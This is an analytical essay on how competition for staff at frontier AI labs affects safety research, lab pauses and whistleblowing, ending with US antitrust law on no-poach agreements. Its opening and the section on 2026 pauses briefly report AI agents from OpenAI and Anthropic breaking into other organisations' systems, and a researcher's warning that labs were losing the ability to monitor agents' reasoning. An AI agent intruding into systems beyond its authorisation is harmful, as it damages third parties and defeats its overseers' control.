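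Labs can lose safety researchers without a rival hiring them. In October OpenAI fired three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them over their safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

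### Moving safety staff within a lab

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it reassigned some members to several other teams, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, which cites CNBC. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Izmailov had already moved to work on reasoning before the company fired him, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Reasoning soon became one of the main ways to make models more capable, so his move looks like a loss to safety, although we can't tell from a team's name exactly what one member did there.

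OpenAI's merger of safety into research in July 2026 is harder to judge. Its safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to influence models and launches earlier and more directly. Glaese, who leads the merged group, has a safety background as the former head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. But a manager responsible for both research and safety may move safety staff to research when a launch is late, and the number of people with "safety"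 in their job title would stay the same.

Outsiders could judge such a merger better if labs published how many people spend most of their time on safety and how much compute those people use. Those figures would also show whether a lab had moved people from product work into safety. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, roughly 3% of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy work. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, but reliability and privacy mainly serve customers, so the move did not give Anthropic 150 more safety researchers.

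### Hiring from nonprofits and universities

Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities over the past few years, according to figures from The Atlantic that ITHome cites. The professors' fields include mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics as well as computer science. The total doesn't show how many went into safety work.

A safety researcher who moves to a lab gains more chips and access to models that nobody outside can study, so they may get more done. The organisation they leave may struggle to replace them. The 2025 count lists 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. If a lab hired three people from METR, that would be about a tenth of its staff. The total amount of safety research might stay the same, but fewer people would be checking the labs from outside. A professor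 who leaves for a lab also trains fewer students, some of whom would have gone into safety.

Researchers also leave frontier labs to do safety work elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and was about to join METR when he wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab invest too little in safety. He doubts that governments will restrain the labs while only insiders can see what the most advanced models do, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

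### People who never start

Lists of departures don't include people who would have gone into safety but took better-paid jobs instead. The closest evidence comes from training programmes, which can ask former participants what they do now.

MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning on safety and 29% were researching it independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS later identified two more, who had answered too late to be counted. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third worked with start-ups meant to make AI safer, which many people would call safety work.

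The 72 respondents made up 46% of those alumni, so about 85 people had not replied. If a fifth of those 85 had gone into capability work, the true share would be about 11%, not 1.4%. Alumni who left safety may well be less keen to answer a survey from a safety programme. *Where do MATS alumni go?* similarly warns that the 123 respondents to a 2025 survey were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. MATS staff have also cited career records with eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capability work, which also puts the capability share at 11% of alumni in either field.

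Fairly few of these trainees seem to go on to capability work. But they had already chosen a safety programme, and the people most likely to choose a job for its pay would not have applied. A proper test would be to survey students equally qualified for both kinds of work about what they were offered and what they chose, and to repeat the survey as pay rises.

A junior software engineer at Anthropic typically earns $250,000 in salary and $125,000 in options, according to 新智元. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that an academic AI researcher needed a similar amount, $392,000, to be in the top 1% in 2021. Pay like this must tempt some people who would otherwise study safety at a university. But labs hire safety researchers too, so the pay may draw them into a lab's safety team instead of out of the field.

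Some of the labs' wealth could also return to safety work as donations. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The money could pay for many safety jobs outside the labs if the founders keep their pledges and choose to spend it that way.

### Safety work that improves products

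Training a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones makes it safer and more pleasant to use. Vallone's research on users in distress could also both protect people and make them trust ChatGPT more. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon has less commercial value, though a lab may need the result before it can release the model.

Rivalry probably pushes safety teams towards work that customers notice, a shift that would not show up in a count of safety staff. This can help, because a lab will more readily pay for safety research that also sells. But a method that keeps today's models well behaved may fail on much more capable ones. It would then have helped the lab earn money and build those models sooner, without solving the problem they pose.

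A researcher's motives aren't enough to distinguish safety work from capability work. It also helps to ask whether a rival lab with no interest in safety would want the result. Such a lab would probably want a better way to make models follow instructions, but would have less use for a test that might delay a launch.

### A growing number and a falling share

A lab's safety team can grow every year while its share of the lab's staff shrinks. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, according to figures in 虎嗅网. If a lab's research staff grew that fast while its safety team grew by only 21%, like the field as a whole, the team's share of research staff would fall by about half. This is a hypothetical calculation, because neither figure measures how fast Anthropic's own safety team grew.

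Which measure matters more depends on the work. Once a researcher has found a reliable way to read a model's intentions, other labs of any size can use it, so the total number of people looking for such methods matters most. But each new model also needs testing, so a lab that doubles the number of models it releases roughly doubles this work, unless it can automate part of it. A safety team that grew by a fifth would fall behind. Chen's memo suggests that testing work was outgrowing OpenAI's safety team in 2026.

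Headcount may also become a poor guide to how much safety work gets done. Mint reported that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote most of it. If AI helps safety researchers nearly as much, 20 people with plenty of compute could do more than 100 people without it. Hiring rivals' safety researchers would then matter less than how labs divide their chips, which Leike complained about in 2024.

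### Do safety researchers gather at careful labs?

People who hold the open-market view expect safety researchers to leave careless labs for careful ones. Leike and Vallone both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Amodei says that Anthropic's research on interpretability helped it recruit. More generally, OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, according to a February 2026 SignalFire report cited by ITHome.

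That ratio covers engineers of all kinds, and many may have moved for interesting work or fast-rising shares. Anthropic was also growing so quickly that it would have gained more people from almost any rival than it lost to that rival. A test of the open-market view would check whether the ratio for safety researchers alone is more lopsided than the ratio for other staff.

A lab's reputation for safety can also attract people who don't share its concern. 新智元 repeats an unconfirmed online story about an applicant who deleted their posts supporting open-source AI, practised arguing that it was a security risk, passed Anthropic's interview on company culture and got a job at $1 million a year. The story illustrates how high pay could weaken the selection that Amodei relies on.

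Even if the best safety researchers gathered at one lab, the public might not be safer. Suppose two labs each have 40 safety researchers and 10 move from one to the other, leaving one lab with 50 and the other with 30. If a disaster at either lab would harm everyone, as in Gan's model, the loss at the weaker lab could matter more than the gain at the stronger one. The move helps if the 10 were getting little done where they were, or if the stronger lab publishes methods that the other uses.

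### Does joining a frontier lab help safety or feed the race?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether they should work at frontier labs. 80,000 Hours has advertised jobs at these labs, including some outside safety. It believes that technical safety research there does good, and that other roles at a lab can also be the best career step for some people. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has defended working there, saying that they do useful research and can influence how the company behaves.

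Critics reply that respected safety researchers make a lab look more careful than it is, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and tell governments that experts have the danger under control. Some critics also object to advertising product and support jobs as a way to make AI safer, arguing that people who take them mainly help the lab sell more.

Anthropic is central to this argument because it presents itself as a safety company while competing for first place. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company's proposals for federal law. Among other complaints, Calvin said that Anthropic was spending heavily on faster AI research, had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and had remarked that "you can't do safety from second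 place". Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals and still speed them up by competing with them. Someone deciding whether to join has to judge which effect is larger and how much their own job would add to each.

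A common defence of joining a frontier lab is that if conscientious people stayed away, less conscientious ones would take their place. Benton says many safety researchers feel caught between this prospect and the risk of taking part in enormous harm. Supporters of the defence don't always mention that being replaceable also limits the good a recruit can do. If a lab could otherwise hire someone nine-tenths as productive, a recruit adds only a tenth of their own output, so a capability recruit speeds up the race very little and a safety recruit adds just as little to safety. Joining therefore makes most sense for someone whose safety skills are hard to replace, and least sense for a star capability researcher, who by the labs' own estimate is worth far more than the next-best candidate.

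An Anthropic researcher who works on capabilities acknowledged in 2025 that this work speeds up AI, and considered that a downside. The researcher thought the work was still justified because Anthropic in particular should have more influence, but would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way about their own work.

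## How competition for staff affects a lab's power to slow down

A lab that stops training more capable models while its rivals continue loses time, and it may also lose capability researchers to labs that are still training. The better the offers those researchers get, the more the lab stands to lose by pausing.

### The cost of pausing alone

The online post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* uses this argument to explain why a lab might never pause. It adds that some capability researchers might break a pause from inside the lab. It also warns that if a lab pauses because its models have become dangerous, researchers who leave can help other labs reach the same level, and any of those labs may fail to stop in time.

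The earlier example of two labs illustrates how far a lab's lead could shrink if staff left during a pause. Lab A has 200 researchers, lab B has 50, and they have equal compute. A reaches a given capability level in 12 months, almost nine months before B. If A pauses for three months and keeps all its staff, its lead falls to just under six months. If 20 of its researchers move to B when the pause begins, the lead falls to 2.7 months, so losing a tenth of its staff shortens A's lead slightly more than the pause itself does. If 44 move, the lead disappears. The example assumes that everyone who leaves joins the same rival and takes no secrets. A's lead would shrink less if they spread out among several labs, and more if they taught B new methods.

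The post suggests ways to keep these researchers at the paused lab. Managers could warn staff when a pause looks likely within a year, plan in advance what everyone would do, or offer unhappy employees several years of paid leave. Leave for researchers would be affordable at first. Paying 200 people $5 million a year each would cost $1 billion, about 2.5% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. But a rival could offer more. A commenter also points out that researchers would be scarce only until tens of thousands of newcomers had learned the work, or until AI could do it.

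Other readers doubt that a pause would leave many people idle. Software companies often move staff between very different teams, and the people who run servers or clean data would do much the same job whatever the lab was training. Only the researchers would need new projects, and the good ones probably have ideas for safety work that they haven't had time to pursue. One reader thinks a lab could easily move them into safety work if a large part of its staff already did it, but not if its safety team was tiny.

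Researchers sometimes leave when they can't get the resources for the work they want to do. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources from experimental projects to the models behind ChatGPT. People who worked on other things were often refused computing power or got too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left over the change, as did Andrea Vallone and the economist Tom Cunningham. Mark Chen rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power.

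These departures support the post's claim that halting someone's project can make them leave. But OpenAI was trying to speed up, and people may resent losing chips to another team more than a halt that applied to everyone. Vallone went on to do safety research at Anthropic, so she might have welcomed a pause.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The post's author would not be surprised if a sudden pause provoked a backlash as large as the one that followed Sam Altman's dismissal.

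On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly offered to match their pay. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

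The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. Employees who cared only about money therefore had good reason to sign, but so did those who were loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrecking the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that staff had come to see Altman's return and the company's destruction as the only possible outcomes.

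Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. Microsoft had plenty of money and chips, and its agreements with OpenAI gave it access to OpenAI's models, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Researchers who left a paused lab for an ordinary rival, however, would lose access to the lab's models. It is also unclear how many of the 700 would have moved, because signing was safe once most colleagues had signed, and nobody had to carry out the threat.

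The dispute was not about a pause. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the last two days of the crisis, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review for the new board later concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. The directors were also removing a popular chief executive and barely explained why. A board that had its chief executive's support for a pause, and could show staff what was dangerous, would probably meet much less resistance. Still, any later board that considers overruling its staff knows that OpenAI's directors gave way within five days.

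### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from each lab broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

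There is little sign that the pauses drove people away. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI in August for Google and Meta, which is consistent with researchers leaving because of a pause. But both had rejoined OpenAI within the past year, and people who change employers that often may have left anyway. Anthropic's pause also does not seem to have deterred Andrew Tulloch, whose reported move there became public nine days after the company disclosed the pause, although he may have decided earlier.

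These pauses were too short and too limited to test the argument well. Few people would change jobs because of a two-week interruption, especially if they could do other research in the meantime and expected training to resume. OpenAI's caution in September also did little to weaken its position against other labs. By 18 November, its GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index.

Some employees wanted their labs to go further. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Six of them said workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Employees who talk to journalists about danger are unlikely to be typical, and a dozen interviews can't show what thousands of their colleagues think. But the post's argument assumes that capability researchers will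 resist a pause, and some evidently would not.

Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, two people who attended the meeting told The Irish Times. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position, that the company will not slow the frontier on its own. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the prospectus also warns that Anthropic's precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. That warning is about competition from rivals' models, not competition for staff. Anthropic does list failing to keep key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, but many companies that aren't considering a pause list it too.

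A long pause could also make staff harder to keep by reducing sales. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter that Yeni Şafak describes. If Anthropic released nothing new for six months while its rivals released new models, it could lose many of those sales. Its shares would then probably fall, which would make a rival's job offer look better by comparison.

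### Letters and pledges

AI researchers have power over their employers because they are scarce and losing them hurts a lab. They could use that power to demand a pause, but a researcher at one lab usually can't tell whether researchers at other labs would do the same.

In February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI tried to overcome this problem in a different dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In an open letter quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*, the employees accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

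"Pacing the Frontier", the July letter asking for US support for tools to slow AI development, applied similar reasoning to the race itself. By 28 July it had more than 1,100 signatures from nearly a dozen companies, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's Superintelligence Labs. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later helped start Thinking Machines Lab, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing these without waiting for the government, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

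The letter is weak evidence that staff can force a lab to slow down. The signatories addressed their request to the government and did not threaten to do anything if their employers carried on. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so the company's staff took little risk by signing too. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, but they would have been less likely to do so if the signatories had asked them to stop training immediately.

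The conditional pledge to stop capability work that *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed in May 2026 would require much more of those who sign. It takes effect only if enough people at every frontier lab sign, so the most reluctant lab could block it. If each of five labs independently had a 70% chance of getting enough signatures, the chance of all five succeeding would be only 17%. Requiring enough signatures at only four of the five would raise the chance to 53%, but the fifth lab could then continue capability work and hire anyone who broke the pledge.

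Managers could also wait for the walkout to end or let AI do more of the work. The pledge would have the most force if it included the few people who can lead a large training run, and they also have the best offers from elsewhere.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic did understand them, he wrote, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

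Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. His warning was about what the race would lead to. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

The resignation encouraged people who had stayed. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models don't pose that threat and that Anthropic was trying its best. Four days after Coxon left, Amodei published an essay calling for labs to improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google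 DeepMind, soon backed him. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and the hacking incidents had alarmed people at several labs.

Coxon's departure took only one researcher out of the race, and Anthropic can probably replace him. It could matter more as a signal to others who might resign, or to a government deciding whether to believe the labs' warnings.

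Staff who stay and disagree can lose their jobs. According to the Associated Press, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October wrote to the company's safety oversight groups that they feared the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired, but whatever the reason, their colleagues may become more cautious about what they tell outsiders. Competition for staff can help protect critics, because researchers whom other labs want to hire have less to fear from dismissal.

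### Shares and the freedom to speak

OpenAI once used employees' shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company also released former staff from the promise. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI.

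Even without such a promise, an employee who expects to lose unearned shares has a reason to keep quiet. At the end of September 2026, unearned option gains at Anthropic averaged almost $9 million per employee, though early recruits probably had far more than later ones. Andrew Benson, who runs the marketplace Hill, told CNN that knowing how much money they would lose had put people off leaving Anthropic, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, however, which shows that at least one senior employee could speak frankly and stay.

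Shares that an employee has already earned have a different effect. If someone owns $10 million of them, warning of danger costs them almost nothing, because one person's warning is unlikely to move the share price much. But a pause that halved the company's value would cost them $5 million. They might readily warn of the danger and yet oppose a pause, unless they thought the danger was great enough to justify the loss.

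In interviews, Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Candidates who want the job can guess which answer the company prefers. One candidate wrote anonymously on the website Blind that they would not be happy about it, though nobody has verified the account.

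According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Amodei argues that Meta was trying to buy commitment to the company's mission, which "cannot be bought". Anthropic's 80% retention rate gives his argument some support, but it covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four-fifths of its staff joined after 2024. Its shares were already rising fast when they joined, and nobody knows how many would stay through a long pause.

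People who have sold their shares can afford to lose their jobs, and they no longer lose money if the company slows down. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026). Hill estimates that 96% of employees hold more than $1 million in shares, although its estimates are rough. It estimated that about 50 held more than $100 million before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and about 600 afterwards. Eligible staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results, as IBTimes UK and Antena 3 report. An eligible employee with $10 million in shares could therefore have sold $1 million worth on the first day, but would still have had $9 million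 invested in the company.

Earlier resignations don't show whether wealth makes people more outspoken. Mills notes that other researchers who quit over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably earned their shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares in the company, but he owns shares in OpenAI. If money was holding people back, resignations and public criticism from Anthropic's staff should increase in 2027, once they can sell more of their shares. Some of those who leave may retire, so what they say about the company will be better evidence than how many of them leave.

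## What the law says about agreements not to poach

If labs hesitate to pause because their researchers would leave for rivals, the labs could agree not to hire from each other. In the United States, executives who made such an agreement would risk prison, and their companies might owe staff three times their lost pay. The risk depends on whether the labs have an agreement and whether it serves a larger joint project.

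### How US courts judge agreements between employers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They require proof of an agreement between at least two independent parties, but a phone call or a handshake can be enough.

Courts condemn some agreements per se, without asking about their effects or the reasons for them. Price-fixing between competitors is the classic example. Employers compete for workers even when they sell different products, so an agreement between them to cap pay fixes the price of labor. An agreement not to recruit each other's staff divides workers between employers, much as two shops might divide a town's customers.

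Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show substantial harm to competition in a particular market, such as the market for experienced AI researchers. The employers can reply that the agreement also helps competition. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. This process takes years and requires expensive economic evidence, and many challengers fail at the first step.

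A no-poach agreement gets this more lenient treatment if it is an ancillary restraint. Suppose two companies design an engine together, and each promises not to hire the engineers the other assigns to the project. The promise serves a lawful project, and the companies might not lend their best people without it. Lawyers call an agreement that serves no such project "naked".

An individual who breaks Section 1 of the Sherman Act faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and a company faces a fine of up to $100 million. Workers can also sue for triple their losses.

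### The Silicon Valley agreements

The best-known agreements began in film animation. In 1986 George Lucas sold Lucasfilm's computer division to Steve Jobs, who renamed it Pixar. Lucasfilm and Pixar agreed not to cold-call each other's staff, which meant not contacting people who hadn't applied for a job. They also agreed to tell each other before making an offer to someone who had applied, and not to outbid each other. The blog Conversable Economist gives this account in long quotations from *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025), a history of the case by Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng.

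Jobs also ran Apple, and similar agreements spread from Apple to other companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*, Apple and Adobe had agreed by May 2005 not to cold-call each other's staff, as had Apple and Google by 2006 and Google and Intel by September 2007. Apple had a similar agreement with Pixar. Google also promised not to cold-call staff at Intuit, which makes accounting software.

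The executives' emails became public through a class action by the workers. Federal judge Lucy Koh quoted many of them in a 2014 order, *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*. When Google tried to recruit from the team behind Apple's web browser, Jobs told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, "if you hire a single one of these people that means war". Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, stopped the recruiting. After a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee in 2007, Google fired the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs forwarded the news to a colleague with a smiley. Google also gave up a planned engineering centre in Paris because Jobs objected to four of the people it wanted to hire, three of whom had already left Apple.

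At least some of the executives knew they were taking a legal risk. Schmidt wanted to tell competitors about Google's do-not-call list in person because he didn't want "a paper trail over which we can be sued later". Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, wrote that he had only a handshake agreement with Schmidt and did not want it widely known.

Palm and Facebook refused to join. Edward Colligan, who ran the phone maker Palm, told Jobs that his proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal". Jobs replied by advising him to look at Apple's patents. In March 2008 one of Google's advisers suggested a truce with Facebook, which had been cold-calling Google's engineers, but Facebook turned it down. Google lost many people to Facebook, and in 2010 it raised all salaries by 10% and gave every employee $1,000. Facebook, now called Meta, began the bidding for AI researchers in 2025.

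Google's raise helps explain how a ban on cold calls could hurt people whom no recruiter would have called. Koh cites evidence that the companies set pay in fixed bands and tried to keep it fair between colleagues. If a rival's offer forced a company to pay one engineer more, the company might have to raise others' pay too. Employees who received offers also told their colleagues what the offers were worth.

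A whistleblower prompted a Justice Department investigation, which became public in June 2009. In September 2010 the department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar and settled with them on the same day. It settled separately with Lucasfilm that December. The first six companies promised that for five years they would not make or enforce any agreement against competing for staff, but they paid no fine and did not have to compensate anyone. According to Morris, Manning & Martin's *Does Cold-Calling Curb Competition?* (2010), the department regarded the no-poaching agreements as illegal per se. It also rejected the idea that they were ancillary to any joint work, because none was limited by place, job, product or time.

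The workers' class action was more expensive for the companies. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel then offered $324.5 million, an average of about $3,750 for each worker after lawyers' fees. Koh refused to approve the offer because the first three companies accounted for 5% of the workers' pay, and at the same rate the other four would have owed at least $380 million. In 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million, which brought the total to $435 million. Animation workers received another $168 million in a related case.

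Because the companies settled before trial, Koh never decided whether the agreements were illegal per se. The case is still a strong warning to AI labs, but it set no precedent on that question.

### What the agreements cost workers

In *Policy Brief: Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, the economist Matthew Gibson (2021) used the sudden end of the agreements to estimate how much they had lowered pay. He compared salaries that workers had reported on Glassdoor between 2007 and 2018 at eight participating companies and at others in the same industries, most often Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. While the agreements lasted, the participants paid about 5% less for comparable jobs. The difference shrank after 2009 and had disappeared by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower during the agreements, though the data on bonuses are much less complete.

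Gibson's *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2024) estimates that the agreements reduced salaries by 5.6%. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* reports that workers lost at least $3.1 billion in total, or about $28,000 each over five years. The settlements therefore returned about 14% of that amount, before lawyers' fees.

This method could produce too large an estimate of the agreements' effect, because Apple and Google grew quickly after 2009 and might have raised pay anyway. But they kept growing after 2012, when the pay gap had already closed, so the end of the agreements is a better explanation for the change in pay. The estimate could instead be too low, because Gibson uses Microsoft as one of his main examples of a company that did not take part, while Posner and Zheng list it among the companies in the wider conspiracy.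 If the conspiracy also held down Microsoft's pay, the true loss was larger than Gibson found.

Posner and Zheng also give a figure of $3.1 billion. They may have taken it from Gibson, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. They describe a conspiracy of more than forty companies over three decades, while Gibson's total covers eight companies and five years.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubted in 2014 that the agreements had achieved much. He wrote in *The Silicon Valley wage suppression conspiracy*, on Marginal Revolution, that employers' cartels rarely last without legal enforcement because a member eventually breaks the agreement. He also argued that workers can find ways to change jobs without making the new employer look like a poacher, and that people who see that nobody at Apple gets outside offers will ask for more money before they join.

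Gibson's results contradict much of this, because the salary reports would include any higher starting pay and they still show pay about 5% lower overall. The group also didn't fall apart and kept absorbing new companies, according to Conversable Economist. But Cowen was right that outsiders threaten such a cartel, since Google had to raise everyone's pay after Facebook refused to join. An agreement between two or three AI labs would have the same weakness if Meta or xAI kept bidding for researchers.

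### Federal guidance and criminal trials

The Justice Department handled the Silicon Valley case as a civil matter, but in October 2016 it announced with the FTC that it would prosecute naked no-poach and wage-fixing agreements as crimes. The two agencies replaced that guidance on 16 January 2025, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and FTC Issue New Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) explains that the new guidelines also cover hiring restrictions in franchises, non-disclosure agreements and fees that workers must pay to leave.

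All the FTC's commissioners supported the 2016 guidance, but the 2025 guidelines passed by three votes to two, as Kozol reports in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against them, became the FTC's chairman four days later. Guidelines do not bind courts, but they indicate what the agencies are likely to challenge.

Prosecutors have struggled to win at trial. The table gives the results of the seven labour-market cases the Justice Department had brought by April 2025, according to Linklaters' *USDOJ lands first criminal labor market success with wage-fixing conviction* and JD Supra's *A Labor of Love*.

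| Case | Alleged agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal | Wage-fixing | Jury acquitted on the antitrust charges |
| Surgical Care Affiliates | No-poach | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| DaVita | No-poach | Jury acquitted |
| VDA | Both | Company pleaded guilty |
| Patel | No-poach | Judge acquitted |
| Manahe | Both | Jury acquitted |
| Lopez | Wage-fixing | Jury convicted |

No jury in these cases convicted anyone of a no-poach agreement, but the reasons differ. In *DaVita*, which involved a dialysis company, the court accepted before the trial that such agreements could be illegal per se, which Jenner & Block calls a significant win for the government. But the judge then told jurors that prosecutors had to prove an intention to end meaningful competition for the workers. Jenner & Block's *The Department of Justice Fails to Persuade Jury in Most Recent No-Poach Prosecution Defeat*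 suggests that these instructions may have mattered more than the evidence. In *Manahe*, the evidence was weak, since nobody had signed the agreement. In *Patel*, a case about aerospace engineers, the judge found that the alleged agreement had so many exceptions that it did not really divide up the workers.

Companies whose agreement has many exceptions may therefore avoid a criminal conviction, but the agreement can still be expensive. The companies in the aerospace case later paid tens of millions of dollars to settle a civil suit by engineers, who did not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

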